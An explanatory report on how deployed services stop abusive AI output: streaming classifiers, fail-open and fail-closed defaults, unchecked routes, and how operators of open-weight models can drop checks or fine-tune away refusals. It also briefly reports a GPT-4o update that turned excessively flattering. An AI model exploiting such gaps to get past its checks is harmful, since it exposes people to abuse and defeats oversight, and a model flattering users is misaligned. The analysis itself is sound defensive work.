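# Stopping AI models from generating abusive content, and enforcing the stop when the operator controls inference

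## How a content check stops a generation, and who is able to remove it

Some people ask generative AI models for abusive text or images, so companies that run these models for the public add safeguards. Some safeguards are part of the model itself, which is trained to refuse such requests. Others are checks, also called guardrails or filters, which are separate programs that evaluate a prompt or an output and can block it. Both kinds run on a computer, and whoever controls that computer, the operator, can usually change what runs there.

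A model is a very large file of learned numbers, called weights, and a small program that uses them to compute output. Running that program is called inference. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers send it requests over the internet. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones in quality.

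### What counts as abusive content

Four categories matter here, and the law treats them very differently. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the clearest case, because making or sharing it is a crime almost everywhere and the maker's stated purpose hardly ever changes that. Statutes differ mainly on edge cases, especially synthetic images in which no real child appears. In *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, OpenAI commits to reporting any confirmed CSAM in its training data to the authorities, including NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for such reports. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* for developers also lists grooming and sexual extortion, both of which can consist entirely of text.

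Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means intimate images of a real person who did not agree to them, including synthetic images. A classifier can detect nudity and perhaps match a face, but it cannot determine from the image whether the person consented. A service that wants to exclude NCII therefore has to block a broader category, such as all sexual images of identifiable people.

Whether text counts as harassment, hate or terrorist material depends even more on context. The same slur can appear in a threat, a novel or a court transcript, and the same manifesto can appear in a recruiter's channel or a historian's archive. Laws also differ between countries, so a sentence may be a crime in one and protected speech in another.

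Product settings follow roughly the same division. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls on running models, found that Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers choose how strictly to filter hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. The CSAM filter has no such setting. Company rules also block much content that would be legal to publish. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, reports tests on political images and religious figures as well as sexual content and extremism.

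### Stopping text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The network takes everything written so far (the prompt, plus whatever part of the reply already exists) and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

The inference program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The loop ends when the program picks an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit. In the basic version, a reply of 500 tokens takes 500 passes through the loop.

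The loop that generates text is ordinary software. The weights only supply probabilities, so they cannot halt the program themselves. A refusal is a reply like any other, and the model produces it because training has made the opening words of "I can't help with that" more probable than the opening words of an answer. A content check, by contrast, is an instruction that someone adds to the program to stop generation if a classifier fires, and anyone who can edit the program can remove it.

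Where should the instruction go? Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, describe the options with a single number, *k*, the count of reply tokens available to the check:

- With *k* = 0 the check has only the prompt. If it fires, the model never starts.
- With *k* somewhere in the middle, the model writes while the check reads the partial reply at set checkpoints. The program stops at the first checkpoint where the check fires.
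- With *k* equal to the full length, the check judges the finished reply, and the program withholds it if the check fires.

A check on the prompt alone has to predict what the model would write, and the prediction will often be wrong. Mishra and colleagues put 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models. About 53% of the prompts were labeled "malicious", but only 8.5% drew a harmful reply from any of the models. That gap probably overstates the problem for abuse, because much of the "malicious" portion consisted of prompt injections, attempts to override a system's instructions, which need not ask for anything abusive. Checking the finished reply avoids the need to predict, but the operator has to generate the whole reply even if it is then discarded. It also works only if the program withholds the text until the check is done. Many chat services display words as the model produces them, so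 the user has already read the reply by the time the check blocks it.

### Stopping an image

Most image generators use diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually refines the whole picture at once. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current picture, and the program removes a little of it. The prompt guides each estimate. *Annotated Hands for Generative Models* (2024) gives 1,000 as a typical number of steps in the original design; later methods use far fewer. *PurifyGen* (2025) explains that many systems carry out these steps in a compressed representation, called the latent space, and convert the result into pixels only at the end.

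A check can read the prompt before the first step, and it can examine the finished picture before anyone sees it. The middle is harder, because the half-made image is a noisy array of numbers that an ordinary image classifier cannot interpret. One way round this comes from the mathematics of the process. *SliderSpace* (2025) writes a single denoising step as

$$x_{t-1} \leftarrow \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

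where $x_t$ is the picture with $t$ steps to go, $\epsilon_t$ is the network's estimate of the noise, and $\alpha_t$ is a number from a fixed schedule. Suppose the noise estimate stayed the same for all the remaining steps. Then the program could apply the formula over and over without running the network again, and arrive at a forecast of the final image. *SliderSpace* uses this forecast for visualisation, but a safety classifier could read it just as well. Its quality depends on timing. Early forecasts are vague, and late ones leave little computation to save.

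A mid-generation check usually does more to prevent exposure with text than with images. Later tokens will not change the first third of a text reply, and the user may already have it. A diffusion image that is one third done is a rough version of the whole image, and the user normally has not received anything. Checking an image only at the end therefore wastes computing time but exposes nobody to the result, unless the service shows previews.

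### Where safeguards live, and who can switch them off

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates safeguards "baked into the model parameters" from external ones that act while a system is running. To determine who can remove a safeguard, it helps to divide the external ones into those in the software around the model and those in the service or hardware underneath.

Some safeguards are built into the model's weights. Developers can train a model to refuse requests for abusive content, or filter its training data to keep it from learning to produce such content. Users cannot remove these safeguards, though clever wording sometimes gets around them. Someone who holds the weights can change the model's behaviour directly by training it further (fine-tuning). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough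 fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at best make this laborious.

Checks run in the software around the model, and a check is often a separate model with its own weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, for example, describes downloadable text models recommended for classifying content against a policy that the operator supplies. Anyone who controls the program can remove a check without training or special skill, and Casper and colleagues call doing so trivial. Even an operator with no malicious intent may want to remove a check, because running it costs money. In some of its launches, OpenAI has spent as much as 16% of total compute on safety reasoning, and a small operator with one graphics card may resent a much lower figure.

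A provider that offers a model as a service can ask customers to identify themselves, keep logs, limit the number of requests, close accounts and withdraw the model. The service's owner controls these measures. Hardware can in principle hold a safeguard too, through trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a chip that run code the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to alter. Someone who runs a modified model on rented machines operates the model but is still a customer of the cloud company, which can cut off the service. If they run the model on a computer at home, there is no cloud company to do this.

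### Users and operators as adversaries

Either the user or the operator may want a safeguard to fail. The user sends prompts to a system that somebody else runs, while the operator holds the weights and can change the program.

Some users do get past the safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a crowd-sourcing exercise that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and it describes methods such as rephrasing a request or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. But a user has to find wording that works while the provider may be watching, and a provider that notices can patch the weakness and close the account. An operator who controls inference faces none of these obstacles, because they can remove the output check instead of having to fool it.

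Most published assurances about safeguards concern the first adversary. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for controlling AI at the point of use and found a commercial basis in production for fifteen of them. The survey also rated each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, made up of four roles (developer, deployer, end user, fine-tuner) at three levels of capability. Output filtering was adequate against two of the twelve, partial against five and inadequate against five. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms' readiness holds only when the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. These ratings are one author's structured judgments, with a second rater on a sample of seven mechanisms, and they do not give a precise failure rate for filters. They rest on evidence from commercial providers and do not cover private machines, but there is little reason to think the scores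 would improve if they did.

A developer who builds an app on top of a hosted model falls between the two adversaries. They control the app and some of the provider's settings, such as the adjustable filters on Google's platform, but never have the weights. The developer counts as an operator for the settings they can change and as a user for everything else.

### One request, two machines

When someone asks a hosted service built like ChatGPT's image generator for a sexual image of a real, named person, the request goes through several checks, which OpenAI describes in order. A language model first compares the request with the company's policy, and the service can refuse before the image model receives anything. If the request passes, a second model, a monitor trained to reason about intent and policy, examines the text together with any photograph the user has uploaded, and can block generation.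 The monitor also examines any generated image before the user sees it, and can withhold it. If a check crashes or times out, the service must either release the content unchecked (failing open) or hold it back (failing closed). OpenAI also bans people for illegal activity and has investigators who watch for those who come back under new accounts.

The system card also reports how OpenAI's complete system handled prompts designed to produce forbidden images. In the sexual category, the stronger of the two new models produced a safe image for 10.4% of prompts, the moderation layers blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% ended in a forbidden image that would have reached the user. Blocking therefore provided nearly all of the protection in this category. Some of the blocks came before any image existed, so the 89.1% figure does not show how often the model would have produced a forbidden image without the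 layers. The prompts were also deliberately difficult, so the figures do not describe ordinary traffic. Even so, the results are a reason not to rely on the image model alone.

OpenAI keeps the weights of that model. Suppose instead that a company hosts a similar open-weight model behind the same layers, and the same person downloads it and runs it at home. The request now goes straight to the inference program. There is no account to close, and no policy model checks the prompt or monitor checks the picture unless this person has installed them. If the download included a check, it is a file that the program need not load. A school or a clinic running the model privately might well load it, which is why Casper and colleagues think such tools are very valuable to release with open weights. But a person who wants the image has no reason to load it. The only other technical safeguard is whatever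 the developer trained into the weights, and that lasts only until someone retrains them. The law still applies, but to the person rather than the program, and usually after the image has been made.

The developer can no longer see any of this once the model is downloaded. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor and limit a model's use after release, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access or discontinue the model, but can do none of this for a downloaded copy. The paper also acknowledges that open weights have real benefits, including private use, independent auditing and versions for languages that big companies neglect. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that developers can still pick up indirect signals, such as by examining altered versions on public repositories or studying abuse of comparable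 hosted systems, but neither method shows what happens on a machine whose owner publishes nothing.

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, its hosted chat model, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when the paper appeared.

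## What deployed services do when a check fires, fails or is missing

A provider that keeps the weights can also keep its checks running, but it still has to decide what happens to a half-written reply when a check fires, and to a request that arrives while the check is down. Providers cover both cases in their technical documentation because developers who build apps on these services have to handle them. Some requests go unchecked because nobody attached a check to that kind of request.

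### When a check fires

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models through an API, which lets a customer's app send requests and receive replies. Since the Claude 4 models, it has run classifiers on replies as they stream to the app. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when a classifier fires, the stream ends with the stop reason "refusal", and the response gives a policy category, such as "cyber", and a one-sentence explanation. The app has already received any text Claude wrote before that point, and only the app can remove it from the user's screen. Anthropic's sample response, for example, includes the fragment "Hello.." with the refusal.

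The developer then has to remove or reword the turn that triggered the refusal, or clear the conversation history. Otherwise the refusals continue, probably because a chat app resends the whole conversation with each new message, so the classifier receives the offending passage again.

These refusals arrive as successful responses (HTTP status 200), so a developer who monitors only error rates will miss them. A refused request in a batch job is also marked "succeeded", but input that fails validation produces an ordinary error. When Claude itself declines a request, the refusal arrives as normal text.

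Anthropic also advises developers to retry refused requests automatically on a different Claude model, so that the user never sees the refusal. This makes sense if many refusals are false alarms, or if the classifier guards against something that only the more capable models can do, which is plausible for cyberattacks. It makes less sense for abusive content, because weaker models can also write threats, so the safety of the retry depends on the second model's checks and refusal training.

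Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud with its own filter, which scores prompts and replies for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at four levels of severity. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a prompt that scores too high produces an error. If the app asks for the whole reply at once, a reply that scores too high normally comes back empty, with the finish reason "content_filter", though in rare cases part of a long reply gets through. If the app streams the reply, the result depends on which of two modes the developer chose.

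### Buffered and asynchronous filtering

In Azure's default mode, the service buffers the reply one chunk at a time, runs the filter on each chunk, and releases it only if it passes. The user may still receive the harmless beginning of a bad reply, but not the chunk that triggered the filter.

Alternatively, a service can use an asynchronous filter, which checks text after the service has sent it. The service sends each token as soon as the model produces it, and stops the stream when the filter finds a violation. In *Content streaming*, Microsoft guarantees that the filter will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters of the violating content, or roughly 170 words of English. In one example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the copyright filter stops the reply. The message reporting the violation covers 991 characters, all of which the service had already sent.

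This delay matters more for some kinds of abuse than others. A thousand characters can hold a complete threat or a sexual message to a child, but only a small part of an extremist manifesto, so stopping a manifesto at that point prevents most of it. Microsoft strongly recommends that apps using the asynchronous mode be able to redact text they have already displayed, and the service reports how many characters the filter has checked to help them do this. An app could display only the checked text, but it would then be buffering again and would lose the speed advantage of the asynchronous mode.

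Developers choose the asynchronous filter for its speed. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for the AI SDK app-building toolkit, passes it on as a fix that users have reported. In *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone who made the switch wrote that the model "started responding in lightning speed". In both cases the aim was to speed up a slow app, not to weaken a safeguard, but the setting also lets text out before the filter has finished checking it.

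Microsoft recommends the default mode for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and suggests the asynchronous one for internal tools and creative writing assistants. Any customer can choose either mode, but under the rules in Microsoft's *Content filtering*, from October 2024, only customers with Microsoft's approval could switch the filter off altogether. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service offers the same two modes, and buffering is also the default there, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*.

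### When Claude ends the conversation

A classifier stops one reply, but in August 2025 Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a whole conversation in its chat apps. Anthropic intended this for extreme cases, such as a user who keeps asking for sexual content involving minors after the model has refused and tried several times to change the subject. The user then cannot add messages to that conversation, but can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

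Unlike a check, this relies on the model's own judgment. The model has to recognise the abuse before it ends the conversation, so a user who has talked it into cooperating will probably not trigger the feature, whereas a check could still fire on the reply. Anthropic introduced the feature mainly as a precaution in case the model has welfare, and less to protect other people. Because it was meant to end a particular exchange rather than keep anyone off the service, the user can open a new chat immediately.

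As with other stops, the surrounding software enforces this one, so a different app could ignore the model's signal.

### When the check returns an error or times out

Azure's filter fails open. Microsoft states that if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. This rule was in Microsoft's undated document in April 2026, and the October 2024 edition has it in nearly the same words, so this is a settled design choice. Microsoft states no exception for particular categories, even though its "sexual" category includes child exploitation. The model's own refusal training still applies when the filter is down, and Microsoft separately monitors the service for signs of misuse.

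The developer's program can detect that the content was not filtered. The response has the normal success status, but an error object with the message "The contents are not filtered" replaces the filter's results. Microsoft lists checking for this object among its best practices. The person using the app sees nothing unusual. If the program discards every reply that comes with the error, the app as a whole fails closed even though Azure failed open. Without that check, the user gets the unfiltered reply.

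Companies that use several model providers often put a gateway between their apps and the models. This program forwards requests and replies and can check them, either by itself or by sending the text to an outside scanning service. Gateways tend to have a setting for whether to fail open or fail closed. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, can use an outside scanner called Vigil Guard, and LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* gives the failure options. API7 describes the failure settings of its gateway, AISIX, in *Guardrail Behavior*. Mend makes a library of guardrails that developers build into their own programs, and covers failures in *Error handling*.

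| Product | Default when a check cannot run | How the failure shows up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | Request completes unfiltered | Error object inside a successful response |
| LiteLLM with Vigil Guard | Blocks | Error to the caller; a log entry if set to fail open |
| API7 AISIX (*Guardrail Behavior*) | Blocks, since version 0.11.0 | Error to the caller; a bypass reason on the usage record if set to fail open |
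| Mend | Request continues | A result marked as a failed execution |

Mend calls its default "fail-safe", but that default lets a request continue when a check fails. In most engineering, the term means that a broken device ends up in a harmless state, like a train whose brakes come on when the air pressure drops, so an operator who reads only the label could easily assume that Mend blocks the request. MuleSoft, another gateway maker, also has a fail-open option. Its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy* returns a "service unavailable" error for a failed check only when the operator has disabled that option.

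Defaults matter because many operators never change them, and software upgrades sometimes do change them. Before version 0.11.0, AISIX failed open by default, so a guardrail configured without a failure setting let every request through whenever the scanning service was down. After the upgrade, the same configuration file blocks those requests.

AISIX's built-in filters for keywords and personal data used to ignore the fail-open setting, so an operator could have turned it on with no effect. Newer versions apply the setting, and if it is on, these filters now release messages the gateway cannot read. API7 tells operators to review their fail-open settings before they upgrade.

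Most of these products treat a timeout like any other failure. Apache APISIX, a gateway that can send text to the scanning service Lakera, handles timeouts, connection errors and unreadable answers with one setting, which blocks by default. Unlike the other failures, timeouts depend on a limit that somebody chose. A generous limit makes users wait when the scanner is busy, while a tight one causes frequent timeouts. If the system fails open, those timeouts let many requests through unchecked even though the scanner never went down.

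### What each choice costs

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, its check is down 0.1% of the time, and 0.2% of requests are abusive. About 1,000 requests arrive while the check is down. If outages occur at random, 2 of those are abusive and 998 are harmless. A service that fails open lets the 2 abusive requests through, while one that fails closed blocks them along with the 998 harmless ones.

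So failing closed blocks 499 harmless requests for each abusive one it stops. That ratio depends only on how common abuse is, so it stays the same however long the check is down.

Whether it is worth blocking 499 harmless requests to stop one abusive request depends on what the check screens for. That seems excessive for insults, but most people would accept it for CSAM, because a blocked user can try again in a few minutes and nobody can undo the making of an abusive image. AISIX stores the failure setting separately for each guardrail, so an operator can have one check fail closed and a less important one fail open.

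If the check misses 5% of abusive requests while it is working, it lets through about 100 a day, fifty times as many as the 2 that get through during outages. On these numbers, an operator with a limited budget should improve the classifier before worrying about the failure setting.

That conclusion depends on random outages, and real ones are often not random. The number of abusive requests that get through a service that fails open is

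$$N \times P(\text{down}) \times P(\text{abusive} \mid \text{down})$$

where $N$ is the number of requests and the last factor is the share of abusive requests among those that arrive while the check is down. The example used 0.2% for that share, the same as for all traffic. If something about a request can make the check fail, the share may be much higher. AISIX, for example, counts text that it cannot decode as a failed check, and the person who sends a request has some control over its format. If 10% of the unchecked requests were abusive, failing open would let through 100 a day, and failing closed would block only 9 harmless requests for each abusive one. The case for failing closed is then much stronger.

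The length of each outage also matters. A check that is down 0.1% of the time might fail for 86 seconds every day, or for almost nine hours once a year. If abusive requests arrive at a constant rate, 730 go unchecked per year either way. But people are unlikely to notice an 86-second outage. During a nine-hour outage, some users will discover that the filter has stopped working, and some of them will tell others, so the share of abusive requests will rise. Failing closed would instead make the service unavailable for those nine hours. If an outsider can make the check fail at will, failing closed also lets them shut the service down for everyone.

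*Circuit Breaker* describes a plugin for a scanning service called AIRS that stops calling the scanner after a set number of consecutive failures, five in the sample configuration. The plugin then approves everything without a scan for a cooldown period, after which it sends a single test request to check whether the scanner is working again. This is a standard way to keep one broken service from disrupting others, and it is sensible for most services, but when it is applied to a safety check, five failed scans can lead to a whole period without any scans.

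### When no check covers the request

The failure setting only matters when a check runs. API7 warns in *Guardrail Behavior* that AISIX runs no checks on its Files routes, the addresses through which customers upload and download files. A keyword filter that would block a sentence in a chat message never receives the same sentence in an uploaded file, so setting the filter to fail closed does not block the upload. The usage records don't show the gap, because they have no marker for the missing check and the fields for guardrail evidence are empty. API7 advises operators to screen uploads before they reach the gateway.

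AISIX has other gaps that matter more for abusive images. The gateway checks requests for images and videos but not the images and videos that come back. An operator who wants the output checked has to rely on the model's provider or add a checker elsewhere. AISIX also does not scan the reasoning text that some models write before their answer. It used to scan some of this text by accident, and an operator whose rule depended on that lost the protection when API7 changed the behaviour.

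These details may change between versions. *Guardrail Policy Behavior*, which describes AISIX 1.11.0, still cautions that some routes do not support checks on both requests and replies. It also describes two ways in which an operator can set up a check that never runs:

- The operator creates a guardrail but does not attach it to anything. The software accepts this as valid, and the guardrail inspects no traffic. The gateway logs a single warning, and the dashboard labels the guardrail "Not attached".
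- The operator attaches a guardrail to one model, then puts that model in a group that shares out requests. A request addressed to the group can end up at that model without the guardrail running, because AISIX goes by the name the caller used.

An operator can make either mistake without bad intent, and a quick test may not reveal the second. The operator might send a forbidden prompt directly to the model, get a refusal, and conclude that the check works, even though all real users' requests go through the group.

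Other products have similar gaps. LiteLLM runs the Vigil Guard check only on requests that name it, unless the operator has switched it on for all requests. Apache APISIX scans only prompts unless it is configured to scan replies too. Azure's filter does not cover audio models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech. The documentation describes each of these gaps, but the person configuring the system has to read it to know about them.

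Microsoft lets an organisation require minimum guardrails for all the models its staff deploy under one Azure subscription, so that a single team cannot leave them out by accident. Microsoft can enforce this rule because it runs the servers.

Nobody can impose such a rule on a copy of Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models. The standard software for running it, Hugging Face's Diffusers library, treats the image checker as optional. If the operator has loaded a checker, the library runs it on every finished picture and replaces any flagged picture with a black image. Without a checker, the library normally logs a warning that unfiltered results should not go into services open to the public. It still generates and returns the picture, leaving empty the field that would report whether the checker flagged it.

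A researcher who studies what the model produces has a good reason to run it without the checker, and so does an operator who has a better checker of their own. The warning helps only a developer who forgot about the checker.

### How often this happens

Microsoft documents that Azure completes a request unfiltered when its filter times out, but documentation cannot show how often this happens. It also describes how the software is meant to work, and a bug could make the real behaviour better or worse.

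The people who run these systems could measure the rate. An Azure customer can count the error objects in its own responses, and AISIX counts the requests it let through because a check failed. But such counts can be too low. *Guardrail Behavior* lists several cases in which text passes without full inspection and AISIX records no bypass. In one, a streamed reply exceeds the buffer and the operator has chosen to release it anyway. API7 doesn't record this as a bypass because the operator asked for it.

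## Experiments on stopping text before it is finished

Commercial filters that release a reply chunk by chunk have to judge it before the model has finished writing it. In 2025 and 2026 several research groups measured how much this reduces accuracy, mostly with checks they had built themselves.

These checks differ in how often they run. A response-level check runs once, on the finished reply. A sentence-level check runs after each sentence, and a token-level check runs after each token. A 500-token reply might get 1 check at the response level, 25 at the sentence level and 500 at the token level. Frequent checks can stop a harmful reply sooner, but the early ones have little text to go on, and each additional check can raise a false alarm.

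### Why half a reply is harder to judge

Checking a reply as it streams adds two errors to the usual misses and false alarms, as Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) point out in *HaloGuard 2.0*. The check can stop a reply that would have stayed harmless, or stop a harmful one after the user has already read the harmful part. These errors arise because the start of a reply may not show whether the rest will be harmful. For example, a reply that begins "The message he sent her said" could continue with a threat that the model is composing for the user to send, or with a quotation in advice about getting a restraining order. A more sensitive check makes late stops rarer but needless stops more common.

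Most moderation datasets give each complete text a single label, which makes it harder to train a classifier to judge unfinished text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two conversations that open with the same harmless passage, but only one later turns harmful. If training applies the final label to every position, the classifier sees the same passage once as "harmful" and once as "harmless", and the best it can do is output a probability of 50% throughout that passage. Training only on complete texts avoids this contradiction, but then there is no reason to expect sensible scores on unfinished text, because the classifier has never seen any.

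In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model, to classify complete replies, then ran it after every token of unfinished ones. They scored it by macro F1, which combines the share of verdicts that are right with the share of cases found, averaged over harmful and harmless replies. A perfect classifier scores 100. The score fell from 92.75 on complete replies to 78.60 on unfinished ones, nearly all because of false alarms. The classifier still caught 98% of harmful replies, but it also stopped 37% of harmless ones, even under a strict rule that required ten tokens with a harm score of at least 0.9 before stopping.

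*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) presents a streaming filter for a narrow policy stated exactly in advance. The filter's results match those of one that waits for the whole text, but it cannot handle paraphrase or context, and most abusive text depends on both.

### The Streaming Content Monitor

To train a classifier on unfinished text, Li and colleagues needed data showing where in a reply the harm was. They built FineHarm, a set of 29,000 prompts with replies, of which about 12,800 are harmful. Some replies came from an existing safety dataset. Others came from a model without refusal training, and three moderation tools labelled these by majority vote. A language model then labelled every sentence. Li and colleagues removed any reply whose sentence labels contradicted its overall label, and marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in each harmful sentence as harmful.

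That last step is crude, since it labels even a word like "kitchen" as harmful if it appears in a harmful sentence. But the classifier trained on those labels reached a macro F1 of 97.91, higher than with two more sophisticated labeling methods. The first compared each word's probability under a safety-trained model and under an uncensored version of it, and its classifier reached 89.92. The second asked GPT-4o-mini to delete words until the text was harmless and labeled the deleted words as harmful, and its classifier reached 92.76.

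The resulting classifier, the Streaming Content Monitor, is a language model with two scoring layers on top. One scores each token, given the prompt and the reply so far. The other scores the complete reply, and exists only during training. The training loss has three parts:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{tok}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{hol}} + \beta L_{\text{logic}}$$

The first two penalise wrong scores for tokens and for whole replies. The third penalises inconsistency between them:

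$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log\left(1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}}\, c_{\text{tok}}\right)$$

Here $c_{\text{hol}}$ is the harm score of the whole reply and $c_{\text{tok}}$ is the highest score of any single token. The loss is large when the monitor rates the reply as harmful without rating any token in it as harmful. Training on both levels is meant to give the early tokens some information about how such replies tend to continue. When Li and colleagues removed the third part, the largest monitor dropped only slightly, from 97.45 to 96.13, but the middle-sized one dropped from 97.91 to 92.53.

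The monitor stops a reply once it has flagged a set number of tokens, four in the main tests. The largest version wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless replies and missed 2.8% of harmful ones. It stopped harmful replies after 18% of their tokens on average, and stopped more than 80% of harmful replies within the first 30% of their tokens.

Harmful replies in FineHarm average about 415 words, so a stop at 18% comes after roughly 75 words. As with Azure's asynchronous filter, a complete threat could already be on the screen by then, unless the service withholds text until it passes the check.

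The test was probably also easier than real use. Li and colleagues started with about 43,600 replies, discarded the third that had contradictory labels, and drew the test replies from the rest. The discarded replies would have included many of the ambiguous cases that a deployed check has to decide.

### How false alarms add up

Repeated checking can turn a very accurate classifier into a poor one. If each check has a probability $p$ of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ checks wrongly stops a harmless answer is

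$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each check has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, one check on the finished answer wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless answers. Running 25 sentence-level checks wrongly stops 2.5% of them, and running 500 token-level checks wrongly stops 39%. To get back to 0.1% overall, the token-level check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.0002% per token.

This helps to explain why classifiers trained on complete replies seemed to do much better on partial replies in Mishra and colleagues' tests than in Li and colleagues' tests, where their performance collapsed. Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on complete replies and tested them on only the first part of each reply. With 30% of the reply, the classifiers reached 85–95% of their full-reply performance on AUPRC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks harmful replies above harmless ones. The best of them, a version of Llama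 Guard, had an AUPRC of about 0.05 with the prompt alone, 0.78 with 30% of the reply and 0.885 with all of it.

Mishra and colleagues asked for one verdict at each length and scored each length separately, while Li and colleagues ran the classifier after every token and stopped the reply once enough flags had built up. A classifier that is fairly good at any one point can still raise a false alarm at some point in a reply. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run the complete monitor, so their results do not show how many harmless replies it would interrupt. The results do show that most of the evidence arrives early, but a monitor still has to use that evidence without acting on every brief spike in the classifier's score.

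### Correlated errors and smoothing

In practice, false alarms are correlated. Two neighbouring checks read almost the same text, so whatever misled the classifier at token 200 is probably still there at token 201. Errors also cluster by subject. An answer about gardening may pass 500 checks without coming near the threshold, while one that quotes a harassing message to explain how to report it may stay close throughout. Correlation usually lowers the share of answers that get stopped, because many of the false alarms hit the same answers, but it also means that the same people keep getting interrupted.

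The simplest remedy is to require two flags in a row before stopping. Lenin and colleagues report that Qwen3Guard-Stream, a token-level check from the makers of the Qwen models, uses this rule. If errors were independent, it would reduce the 39% in the example to 0.05%. But if a false flag had a 50% chance of being followed by another, with the overall rate still at 0.1% per token, stopping at the first flag would interrupt about 22% of harmless answers, and requiring two in a row would interrupt about 12%. The rule would then reduce interruptions by a factor of about two instead of several hundred.

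The Streaming Content Monitor stops a reply after a set number of flags, wherever they occur. Raising that number from one to ten increased the share of correct stops from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful replies caught from about 99% to 91%. In a long enough answer, isolated false flags will eventually reach any fixed total. FineHarm is poorly suited to testing for this because its harmless replies average only about 216 words. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of being falsely flagged and the limit were four flags, the monitor would wrongly stop 0.2% of 500-token answers but nearly three quarters of 5,000-token ones. Counting only the flags in a recent stretch of text would avoid most of these false stops.

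Averaging scores over a window of tokens also removes isolated spikes, but it delays the stop, and some of these rules cannot stop a very short reply. Lenin and colleagues warn that this failure is easy to overlook because benchmarks contain few harmful replies of one to three tokens. It matters for abuse because a slur or an instruction to a vulnerable person can be that short. Their English check therefore stops a reply if one token scores at least 0.975 or two consecutive tokens each score at least 0.70. Their multilingual version needs three consecutive high scores, so it cannot stop a two-token reply.

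### Checking by the sentence

A check that runs less often has fewer chances to raise a false alarm and more text to judge each time. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the reply roughly sentence by sentence. It splits the text at commas and full stops, and also at decimal points, so the average chunk is about ten tokens long.

SentGuard holds each chunk of a reply in a release buffer and sends it to the user only after it passes a check. While the model writes one chunk, SentGuard checks everything up to the end of the previous one. This adds very little delay because the check normally finishes before the model does. Each check takes 36 milliseconds, and at 160 tokens per second the model needs about 62 milliseconds to write the next chunk. An average reply has 16 chunks, so pausing the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds. Checking while the model writes adds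 only 36 milliseconds, because only the last chunk's check runs after the model has finished. These figures come from replayed replies, not a live service.

Yu and colleagues compared SentGuard with other checks on five benchmarks, including their own, StreamSafe. SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful replies within the first two chunks and 7.41% of harmless replies at some point. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which has 8 billion parameters to SentGuard's 4 billion, flagged on average 69.6% of harmful replies within two chunks and 9.3% of harmless ones overall.

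The gap between Qwen3Guard-Stream and SentGuard varies a lot by benchmark. On StreamSafe, which has the same kind of data that SentGuard trained on, Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 37% within two chunks and SentGuard flagged 90%. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous plus harmful contrasts, they flagged 90% and 92% respectively. Training on partial replies seems to matter more than model size. Without that training, SentGuard's score on WildGuardTest, another outside benchmark, fell from 89% to 61%. By comparison, StreamSafe results barely changed when Yu and colleagues swapped the underlying model for one several times larger.

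Qwen3Guard-Stream was also trained on the point where harm begins, but its developers located that point differently. According to Lenin and colleagues, the developers had a model continue each unfinished version of a harmful reply several times, then scored the continuations with a response-level check. They marked the start of the harm at the first version whose continuations were mostly unsafe, if a language model acting as judge agreed. Streaming still reduced accuracy somewhat. On six English benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter streaming versions averaged F1 scores of 81.0 and 80.4 for harmful replies, while response-level versions of the same sizes both averaged 83.6.

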